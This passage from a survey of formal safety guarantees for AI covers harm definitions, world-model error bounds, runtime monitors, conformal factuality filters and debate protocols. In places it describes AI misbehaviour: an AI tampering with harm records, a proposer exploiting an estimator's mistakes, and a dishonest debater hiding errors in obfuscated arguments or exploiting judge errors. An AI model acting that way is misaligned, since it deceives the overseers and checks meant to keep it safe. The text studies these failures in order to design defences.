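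This helps explain a dispute, since the manufacturer and Bob can see exactly where they differ. For a specification, it means that much of the informal judgement now lies in choosing the default and the list of options. Someone has to make these choices for every situation the system may meet, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for doing so.

Researchers also dispute the definition itself. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that it is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Their own definition compares the action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues respond with the example of a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the rival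 definition implies that the doctor did no harm.

Some definitions of harm also can't be measured directly. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) contrasts two that researchers use for medical treatments. Counterfactual harm exists if some patients do worse on a treatment than they would have done on the standard one. "Interventionist" harm depends only on utility across the population. The alteplase trials show how much the two can differ. If their death rates of 17.3% on the drug and 20.5% on placebo are exact, the drug reduced deaths overall. But nobody receives both treatments, so the trials can't show what share of patients died on alteplase but would have lived on placebo. It could be anywhere from 0 to 17.3%. For symptomatic bleeding in the skull, with rates of 8.0% and 1.3%, the range is 6.7% to 8.0%. The trials therefore can't establish whether alteplase meets a specification that limits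 counterfactual deaths to 1%, and neither could a larger trial of the same kind.

A narrow definition can still be useful. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help an expert by reducing the number of possible answers. In the paper, a system causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. This definition is an explication of harm in Carnap's sense. The method looks for settings that, under stated assumptions, keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. A hospital could use such a guarantee for a diagnostic tool, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee about patient outcomes.

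Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, adopt a version of the causal definition as a starting point for safety specifications. They admit that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Part of the challenge is computational, since Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general. They expect this to matter little because the models will have few variables, but a world model that covers a hospital would have a great many variables.

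### Guarantees from a sufficient condition

Developers don't need a complete definition of safety if they have a condition that is clearly sufficient for it. They prove that the system satisfies the condition, and people need only accept that anything satisfying it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions "conservative".

Suppose a factory wants to ensure that a robot arm never hits anyone. The arm reaches 0.9 m and can stop within half a second, and people nearby move at no more than 2 m per second. The factory's rule is that the arm must begin braking whenever someone comes within 2 m. That person can move at most 1 m closer before the arm stops, so they remain out of reach. Given accurate sensors, the rule prevents every blow, and nobody has to decide whether a light tap counts as harm. But the rule also prevents the arm from ever handing anyone a tool, even though this would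 usually be harmless.

The same approach can deal with ambiguity. Under the four readings of the park's price list, the cheapest entry cost at most $35.75, so a chatbot that tells the visitor to bring $35.75 is right under all of them, although the visitor may carry slightly more than necessary. A developer could similarly require that a system cause no harm under any definition that experts consider reasonable.

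A specification that prohibits harm can forbid every available option. If Bob's car can only hit the fence or do nothing, and the default is that he is unhurt, then both options count as harm under H1 and H2. The specification's designers would then have to use strict harm or rank the options.

Refusing to act isn't always safe either. A dose calculator that always returned zero would deny some stroke patients a treatment they need. Causal definitions can treat a failure to act as a cause, so withholding the treatment could count as harm. A conservative condition is most useful when the system has a fallback that everyone accepts. A dosing assistant can refer unusual questions to a pharmacist, but in a stroke the delay may hurt the patient.

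A necessary condition for safety is useful in the opposite way, because any system that violates it is unsafe. With both conditions, a developer can approve some behaviour, reject some, and ask people to judge only the rest.

### Can a program resolve every ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues, whose comparison of the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code appears in an earlier section, also have a theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook that lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables *n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, where *k* is at least 9. For polynomial number *e*, the book defines two numbers:

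- *n*<sub>e</sub> is the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation *p*<sub>e</sub>(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers
- *r*<sub>e</sub> = 1/(*n*<sub>e</sub> + 1)

The author then remarks that (*r*<sub>e</sub> + 1)² = *r*<sub>e</sub>² + 2*r*<sub>e</sub> + 1. This is school algebra, but it makes sense only if *n*<sub>e</sub> exists. Two polynomials with *k* = 2 show the difference:

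- For *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *n* − 3, the equation has a solution when *n* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but not when it is 4. So *n*<sub>e</sub> = 4 and *r*<sub>e</sub> = 1/5.
- For *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0. So *n*<sub>e</sub> does not exist.

Lean can accept a translation even in the second case. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so *r*<sub>e</sub> becomes 1 and the identity holds. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation, because the English refers to a number that doesn't exist. A faithful translator should not translate the remark in this case, so it must determine whether *n*<sub>e</sub> exists.

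They measure how hard this is with the Solvability Complexity Index, the smallest number of successive limits needed to solve a problem. A problem has index 0 if some program always stops with the right answer. It has index at most 1 if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, has index 1. One can answer "no" while the program runs and switch to "yes" if it stops.

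Deciding whether *n*<sub>e</sub> exists takes two limits:

1. Check whether some *n* up to a bound *B* has no solution in which every *x* is at most *s*.
2. Let *s* grow. The answer settles on whether some *n* up to *B* has no solution at all.
3. Let *B* grow. The answer settles on whether *n*<sub>e</sub> exists.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that one limit isn't enough, so even a device that could solve the halting problem couldn't always decide whether *n*<sub>e</sub> exists. They then add alternating "for every" and "there exists" conditions to the definition, which gives a family of definitions with index exactly *l* for each whole number *l* ≥ 2. No finite number of limits is enough for all the families together, so the index of the whole problem is infinite. When they say informally that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", they mean any problem with a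 finite index.

The result depends on requiring a translator to never be wrong, to handle every *e* and *l*, and to always answer, either with a faithful translation or with "this statement cannot be translated". It also depends on assuming that the remark has no faithful translation if *n*<sub>e</sub> doesn't exist.

That last assumption is open to question. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present King of France is bald" means, in part, that there is a present King of France, so the sentence is false. On this analysis, the textbook's remark means "there is a smallest *n* with no solution, and the identity holds for the resulting *r*". A translator can write that in Lean for every *e* without knowing whether it is true. The difficulty is then in proving the statement, not in translating it. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such sentences are neither true nor false when the thing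 they refer to doesn't exist, which fits Bastounis and colleagues' assumption better.

Even under their assumptions, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a single program that is right about every definition in the list, but not a program that is right about the definitions people actually write. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. People who define "the smallest *n*" with some property usually have a reason to think such an *n* exists.

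The ambiguities in earlier sections were also of a different kind. Resolving them meant choosing among several meanings of "density" in Erdős problem 741 and looking up the meaning of **F** earlier in the book for the linear algebra exercise. Neither task involves an unsolvable problem. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why current AI systems mistranslate ordinary texts, and it gives no reason to think that better systems would still make most of these errors.

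The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a reliable translator would often have to give that answer. Such a translator could require a Lean proof that each defined object exists before using the object. For *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *n* − 3, it would prove that *n*<sub>e</sub> is 4 and continue. If it found no proof, it would send the definition back and ask the author why the number exists.

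## Can the error in a world model be bounded or detected?

A faithful specification is of little use if the world model is wrong, and no proof can show that the model is right. Developers can still estimate how often the model is wrong, include that estimate in the guarantee, and watch for signs of error while the system runs.

### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest bound in a footnote. Suppose somebody has proved that a system satisfies its specification for *n* steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system satisfies the specification in reality is then at least

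**(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>**

If a world model has an independent probability ε of being wrong at each step, the probability that it is right at all n steps is (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, a property proved for 1,000 steps is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 0.37. With ε = 0.000001, that probability rises to 0.999 for 1,000 steps, but it is 0.37 for a million steps.

The formula assumes, though the footnote doesn't say so, that the chance of an error is still at most ε when the model has been right at every earlier step. Suppose instead that each run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely at any step. The chance of error at each step is 0.001, but no run is free of errors. Without the extra assumption, the guaranteed chance of an error-free run is only 1 − *n*ε, which is zero here.

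Dependence between errors can also help. If a model is wrong about one patient in 1,000 and right about all the others at every step, the property holds for a randomly chosen patient with probability at least 0.999, however long the treatment lasts. So a developer needs to know how errors are distributed as well as how common they are.

One can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the model is right in all *N* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/*N*. Showing that ε is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.000001 takes about 3 million. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that such tests must present each situation with exactly the probability it has in real use. He considers this feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000.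 Aviation authorities expect some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and he cites a calculation that testing for this could take 114,000 years.

Even a well-tested estimate can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but it may rise above that if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

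A world model's errors can also affect which actions an AI system chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 1,000 and rates every misjudged plan above all the others. A planner that compares 1,000 independent plans has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged plan, and it will then choose one. An error rate measured on typical plans would therefore be far lower than the error rate among the plans the system carries out.

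### The probability of perfection

Regulators often ask how likely a system is to fail, and a proof doesn't directly give them a number. The software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood suggested a link between the two, which Rushby develops. Assessors estimate the probability that a system is "perfect", meaning that it will never fail, however long people use it. A perfect system can't fail, so:

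**P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)**

A program that provably meets its specification is correct, but it is imperfect if the specification is mistaken. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams using similar methods might have written for the same task. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail. For one particular program, it is an assessor's degree of belief that the program is perfect.

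A proof makes it more likely that a program is perfect, but the specification or the domain assumptions could still be wrong, and that soon becomes the main source of doubt. Suppose a verified program has a 1% chance of such an error, and would fail on 1% of uses if it had one. Ignoring the much smaller chance that the proof checker is wrong, the probability of failure on the next use is 1 in 10,000.

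Doubt of this kind has different effects from a chance of error at every step. A system that fails at random on one use in 10,000 is about as likely to fail on its next use as the system above, and both average 10 failures over 100,000 uses. But the randomly failing system is almost certain to fail at least once in those uses, while the system above has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing about 1,000 times. That small chance of many failures could be worse for a health service that installs the same dosing assistant in every hospital, because all of them would have the same fault.

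Experience can reduce the doubt. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how the probability of perfection should change as a system works without failure in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. In the example, 1,000 uses without a failure would reduce the probability of imperfection from 1% to less than one in a million. But if an imperfect system fails only once in a million uses, the same record leaves that probability at almost 1%. A good record is therefore weak evidence about assumptions that fail only in rare conditions, like those of the Warsaw landing.

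*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies the idea to systems with a backup. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor.

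Littlewood and Rushby show that when a complex system has a simple backup, the probability that both fail is at most the probability that the main system fails multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect, provided both probabilities are known. This works because whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the situation. One can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex systems, because a situation that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other.

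In practice, assessors are unsure of both numbers, and one mistake could affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for shared faults, and assume that any such fault makes the whole system fail. The first row below uses their example figures. The second uses lower values that they also consider plausible, and the third assumes that the backup is certainly free of faults of its own:

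| Main system fails | Backup is imperfect | Shared fault (*C*) | Bound on failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

From the first row to the second, the product of the separate probabilities falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bound only halves. Littlewood and Rushby took their value of *C* from a limit recommended by British nuclear assessors, who hold that some doubt about shared causes always remains. An assessor might put *C* at 1% for a medical assistant with a world model that covers patients and staff. The bound would then never fall below 1%, whatever the developers proved about the software.

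### Several models at once

All these calculations need a probability for the model being wrong. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can justify one, so a verifier can use a set of models and prove a bound that holds for each of them. Suppose a patient's kidneys may or may not be working normally, and doctors can choose between two drugs. The table shows the risk of serious bleeding:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
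|---|---|---|
| Model 1: the kidneys work normally | 1% | 3% |
| Model 2: the kidneys work poorly | 12% | 4% |
| Average, if model 1 has a 90% probability | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Worst case | 12% | 4% |

Drug A looks safer on average, but that depends on the 90%. If the specification limits the risk to 5%, only drug B satisfies it under both models. Drug B's 4% bound holds whichever model is right, and for any mixture of the two kinds of patient. It may not hold if both models are wrong, for example because the patient takes another drug that neither model includes.

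The bound on risk also depends on whether the same model has to be right throughout. Suppose one model puts the risk of bleeding during a two-week treatment at 1% in the first week and 5% in the second, and another puts it at 5% and then 1%. If either model is right for both weeks, the total risk is just under 6%. If the world may follow one model in the first week and the other in the second, the verifier has to allow for 5% in both weeks, or almost 10% in total. Dalrymple and colleagues' world model returns a separate set of distributions at each step, so it gives the higher figure unless its states record which model applies. The higher bound is safe, but it could rule out a treatment that would meet the risk limit under either model.

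Developers can use the same approach when an AI system learns. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a method called safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and lets the system change its behaviour only if the change is provably an improvement under all of them. The method needs a lot of data and works mainly for small problems. Delgrange presents extending it to larger ones as a research goal.

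### Bounds from cautious theories

A worst case over a set of models gives a far-fetched model as much influence as one that has predicted well for years. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the evidence to decide which models to include. They imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could be wrong, but the highest risk that any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk.

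Their method works as follows:

1. The system starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each.
2. As observations arrive, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours theories that predicted the observations well.
3. It ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and those above it.
4. For each action the AI proposes, it finds the highest risk of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts, and blocks the action if this exceeds a limit.

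Here is an example with four theories and α = 0.02:

| Theory | Current probability | Risk of harm from the action | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 30% | 1% | Yes |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | Yes |
| 4 | 1% | 90% | No |

The probability-weighted average risk is about 3%, but the method uses 20%. With a limit of 5%, it would block the action even though the average risk is below the limit.

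Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than a small probability δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the method never drops the true theory and so never underestimates the risk. This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the true theory starts at 25%, the chance that its probability ever falls to 2.5% is at most one in ten. If all four theories above started at 25%, α = 0.02 would give a bound that holds with probability at least 90%.

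The guarantee requires more caution when there are many theories. With a million equally likely theories, the same 90% would need α to be below one in ten million. A theory with a probability of only one in a million could then block an action by predicting disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple simulated game. In each run, an AI chose up to 25 times among ten options with different average rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about how the rewards worked. With α close to 0, the method blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the method blocked very little. In between, it did about as well as a simple average over the theories. The guarantee gives no information once α exceeds 1/1,024,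 so no proof supported the larger values that allowed more reward.

The game also shows how small risks add up. With a risk limit of 10% per action, even a version given the true theory allowed many explosions. Twenty-five actions at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues note that if it isn't, with enough independent data the probabilities concentrate on the theories that best predict the observations. But those theories may still be wrong about harm. In the Pennsylvania case, a system might have considered many theories about how a dose per kilogram affects bleeding, all of which assumed the recorded weight was correct. Even the most pessimistic would have underestimated the danger of giving 90 mg to a patient who weighed 160 pounds.

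Data can't distinguish between some theories. Suppose that under one theory an action is harmful if someone gets hurt, and under another it is harmful if the system records that someone got hurt. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations. An AI that learned the second could avoid "harm" by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories and treating tampering as a harm, so that the AI has a reason to avoid the first attempt at tampering. This works only if someone has thought of tampering and made sure that it counts as harmful under one of the theories.

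The method is attractive for informal claims because developers don't have to write a definition of harm. They could describe harm in ordinary language, and the theories would include different interpretations. But the system still needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce such data to future work. They also note that nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for realistic theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

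Bengio and colleagues published the work at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cited the bound that February and proposed "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to building superintelligent agents. In 2026, Delgrange still described world models that report their own reliability during use as a research goal.

### Checking the model while the system runs

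A developer can also look for errors in a world model as they happen. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for this. It is meant for machines such as cars and robots, which move continuously while their software makes decisions in discrete steps.

ModelPlex takes a model that has already been proved safe and derives a formula that compares the machine's state before and after each step, along with a proof that the formula is the right one to check. A computer on the machine evaluates the formula with sensor readings. Some checks test the controller's decisions before they take effect, and others test the physical results. If a check fails, a simpler fallback, such as emergency braking, takes over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states the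 main theorem, which is that the system is safe whenever the formula is true of the current measurements and control choices.

The hourly drug treatment from an earlier section shows the idea in a simplified form. In that model, a patient receives 10 mg every hour and keeps 40% to 60% of the drug between doses, so the amount never exceeds 25 mg. The check that follows is:

**0.4 × old amount + 10 ≤ new amount ≤ 0.6 × old amount + 10**

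A patient with failing kidneys, who keeps 80% of the drug between doses, has 10 mg after the first dose and 18 mg after the second. The model allows at most 16 mg after the second dose, so the check fails and the pump can stop two doses before the amount would pass 25 mg.

Measurement error makes detection harder. Suppose the blood test can be wrong by up to 3 mg, and the monitor raises an alarm only if no error within that limit could explain the difference between one reading and the next. Even if every reading is exact, the alarm comes only at the fourth dose, when the patient already has 29.5 mg. A stricter monitor would react sooner but also stop the treatment of many patients who fit the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to such uncertain measurements.

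The fallback can also fail. The proof that the system could recover if the fallback intervened as soon as a violation began relies on the model, which the violation has just shown to be wrong. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, a monitor may notice this only when the car brakes, and emergency braking may then take longer than the proof allows. In other cases recovery is impossible, such as when a monitor detects a problem only after a machine has made and released a dangerous virus.

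Developers also have to choose what to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, on which two of an Airbus A340's four engines stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but a fault in the chosen computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check conditions that matter for the safety of the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel is in each tank, because checking each component against its own requirements can miss such problems.

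No monitor can check a variable that nobody measures. If the patient on the hourly drug also takes a blood thinner that the model leaves out, the amount of the first drug may match the predictions while the patient bleeds. At Warsaw, a monitor would have needed some way to detect the ground other than the shock absorbers. In the Pennsylvania case, a second set of scales could have revealed the error, but someone would first have had to consider that the weight might be wrong.

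A system can be more careful where it has little data. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot's data doesn't include them. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should mark such a route as uncertified because the robot has rarely been there, even if no observation has contradicted the model. If forklifts started to use the main corridor, where the robot has plenty of data, this check would not protect it before its sensors detected one.

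## Can human judgement be an input to a theorem?

People can often judge case by case whether advice is misleading or a medical study is badly flawed, even when they can't define these concepts and no sensor can measure them. The tax program in an earlier section relied on this kind of judgement when it left an official to decide whether a home was someone's "principal residence". A theorem can likewise leave a concept undefined, take people's verdicts as given, and state a property of a procedure that uses those verdicts.

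Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle. In a proof assistant, the oracle can be a variable that stands for any function from questions to answers. Nobody then has to define "misleading", but the theorem can only be about the oracle's answers.

### Calibrating a filter on human verdicts

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make a language model's answers more reliable by deleting the claims it is least sure of. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any measure of uncertainty into a guarantee with a chosen error rate. The method works as follows:

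1. A language model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. One way is to ask the question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of calibration answers as correct or incorrect.
4. For each calibration answer, the software finds how high the threshold must be to delete every incorrect claim.
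5. From these values, it chooses a single threshold for all future answers.
6. When a new answer arrives, it deletes the claims that score below the threshold and merges the rest.

Suppose one calibration answer is about alteplase, and the scores run from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Alteplase dissolves blood clots | 0.95 | Yes |
| The stroke dose is 0.9 mg per kg | 0.80 | Yes |
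| The maximum for a stroke is 100 mg | 0.60 | No |
| The maximum for a heart attack is 100 mg | 0.30 | Yes |

The threshold has to be above 0.60 to delete the error, so this answer's value is 0.60. Such a threshold also deletes the last claim, which is correct.

With *n* calibration answers and an error rate of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* values, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

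To see why this works, imagine that somebody also labelled the next answer. There would then be 100 values, and if the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, in which case the threshold is high enough to delete all its errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem is that

**1 − α ≤ P(all remaining claims are correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)**

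In the example, the probability is between 90% and 91%. This is a proved bound for future answers, unlike the measured accuracy of the chatbot policy checker in an earlier section. The bound holds no matter how bad the language model or the scores are, though bad scores lead to more deletions.

The method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 labelled answers the limit is 1%, and a rate of one in a million would require 999,999. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 answers, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, so a hospital that calibrates once might get 87% without knowing it.

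Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in labels that crowd workers made for earlier research. The table shows how often every claim in an answer was correct:

| Questions | Before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
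| Google searches | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The filtered answers are not always useful. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 described four people with that name, and the filter kept only the description of a blues musician. On another question, GPT-4 had to compute *i*<sup>5</sup> + *i*<sup>−25</sup> + *i*<sup>45</sup>, where *i* is the square root of −1. It got the second term wrong and answered 3*i* instead of *i*. The filtered answer had correct steps for the other two terms but no final sum.

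### Topics, chains of reasoning and missing warnings

An overall rate of 90% can hide poor results on some topics. If nine in ten questions concern adults and the rest concern children, the filter could be right for 95% of the questions about adults but only 45% of those about children. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues whose guarantees hold across different groups of questions. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) cites similar work by Liu and Wu. It also extends the method to chains of reasoning. Because a step in a chain makes sense only if the steps it depends on are kept, the software records these dependencies and never keeps a step without its premises.

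Two papers from 2026 develop this further. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* proves the same lower and upper bounds as Mohri and Hashimoto for chains of claims in scientific text. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* applies factuality control while the model is still reasoning, and offers a choice of two guarantees. "No-false" means the result contains no incorrect steps, and "no-miss" means it includes all the correct ones. A doctor who wants to see every reason against a treatment might prefer "no-miss", but it covers only steps that appear in the model's reasoning, which may leave out the most important reason.

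All these guarantees require new questions to resemble the calibration questions. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions, including the new one, carries no information. It fails if a hospital calibrates the filter on its stroke ward and then uses it in paediatrics, or if the developer updates the language model, and the filter gives no warning in either case.

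The labels may also be wrong. If people would mark 5% of the filtered answers correct despite an error, a guarantee that 90% are correct falls to 85%. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help.

In principle, people could label claims as harmful or harmless instead of correct or incorrect, and the theorem would still apply. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee works for any definition of correctness, as long as somebody can answer yes or no. But their method for reducing the number of labels needed assumes that an answer is acceptable exactly when each of its claims is, which isn't true of harm. An answer might give the right dose of alteplase and then warn against using it in patients with internal bleeding. If the warning has a low score, the filter deletes it, and the remaining answer is correct but dangerous. People could judge each shortened version of the answer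 as a whole, which the theorem allows, but this takes much more work. The theorem also assumes that saying nothing is always acceptable, which may not be true when a patient is having a stroke.

### One question at the end of an argument

People can label a short biography, but not an answer whose justification runs to thousands of steps. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate such an answer in front of a human judge. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The 2018 theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this assumption for the honest debater.

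One of their examples is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so the oracle decides it. Debater A carries out the instructions and writes down every step with its reasons. Debater B looks for a mistake and may object to one step, such as excluding a particular study. In that case, the judge considers only that study.

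In one version, the theorem is that if a procedure reaches its answer in *T* steps, some of which consult the oracle, there is a debate about the answer in which:

- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power
- the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*
- the judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is

The theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and that the debaters can predict its answers. It also assumes that the judge can question separate copies of each debater that can't coordinate, and that a person with enough time could have checked the procedure step by step.

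People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers vary. Debater A must predict, for example, that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study. If B objects, the judge polls people, and A wins if the result is close to the prediction. The number of people to poll grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much a small change in people's opinions can affect the final answer. If a conclusion needs 100 separate judgements to be "yes", lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. *K* can then be as high as 100, and polling takes more work than checking every judgement would.

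The constants are also very large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the number of samples grows and did not try to make the constants small. They also formalised this version in Lean, with somewhat different constants, so there is already a machine-checked theorem about a procedure that consults people on informal questions.

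*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge needs to read if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation by a circuit with about a million logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other uses 20 bits to name a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, 23 bits in total. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single AI system could convince a judge with similar efficiency when the computation consults an oracle.

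Unlike logic gates, human judges make mistakes. If a judge is wrong about 1% of questions and an argument has 1,000 steps, the judge would side with B on about ten steps where A is right. B needs only one such step to win, and an AI system trained against human judges may be able to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

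### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument. In a recursive debate, A gives only a few subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and A breaks that one down further. This makes the debate much shorter, but it gives a dishonest debater a way to win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an example from Beth Barnes. Take a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Debater A claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Debater B knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but not which. If exactly one in ten is false at each level, B has a one-in-a-million chance of following the error through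 six levels by guessing. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in her experiments.

In the new protocol, debater A, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and debater B, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. B no longer has to find the flaw. A then chooses one subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. Before the last round, A earns points by predicting inconsistencies between B's successive estimates. In the last round, A's points depend on the difference between B's estimate and the person's verdict.

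If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, B gives each a 90% probability of being true. Suppose A says that one of these probabilities is too low and a person then judges that subclaim. A gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. A's average gain is zero, so A no longer benefits from hiding the error.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover with a good argument gets an average payoff of at least a certain amount, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power can keep the average payoff close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Training can therefore reward honesty, although the judge may still be wrong about particular questions.

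A good argument here has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with ρ, which is 4 in this case. For a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the conclusion with ten subclaims. A prover that knows only an unstable argument loses even when it is right. Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the others.

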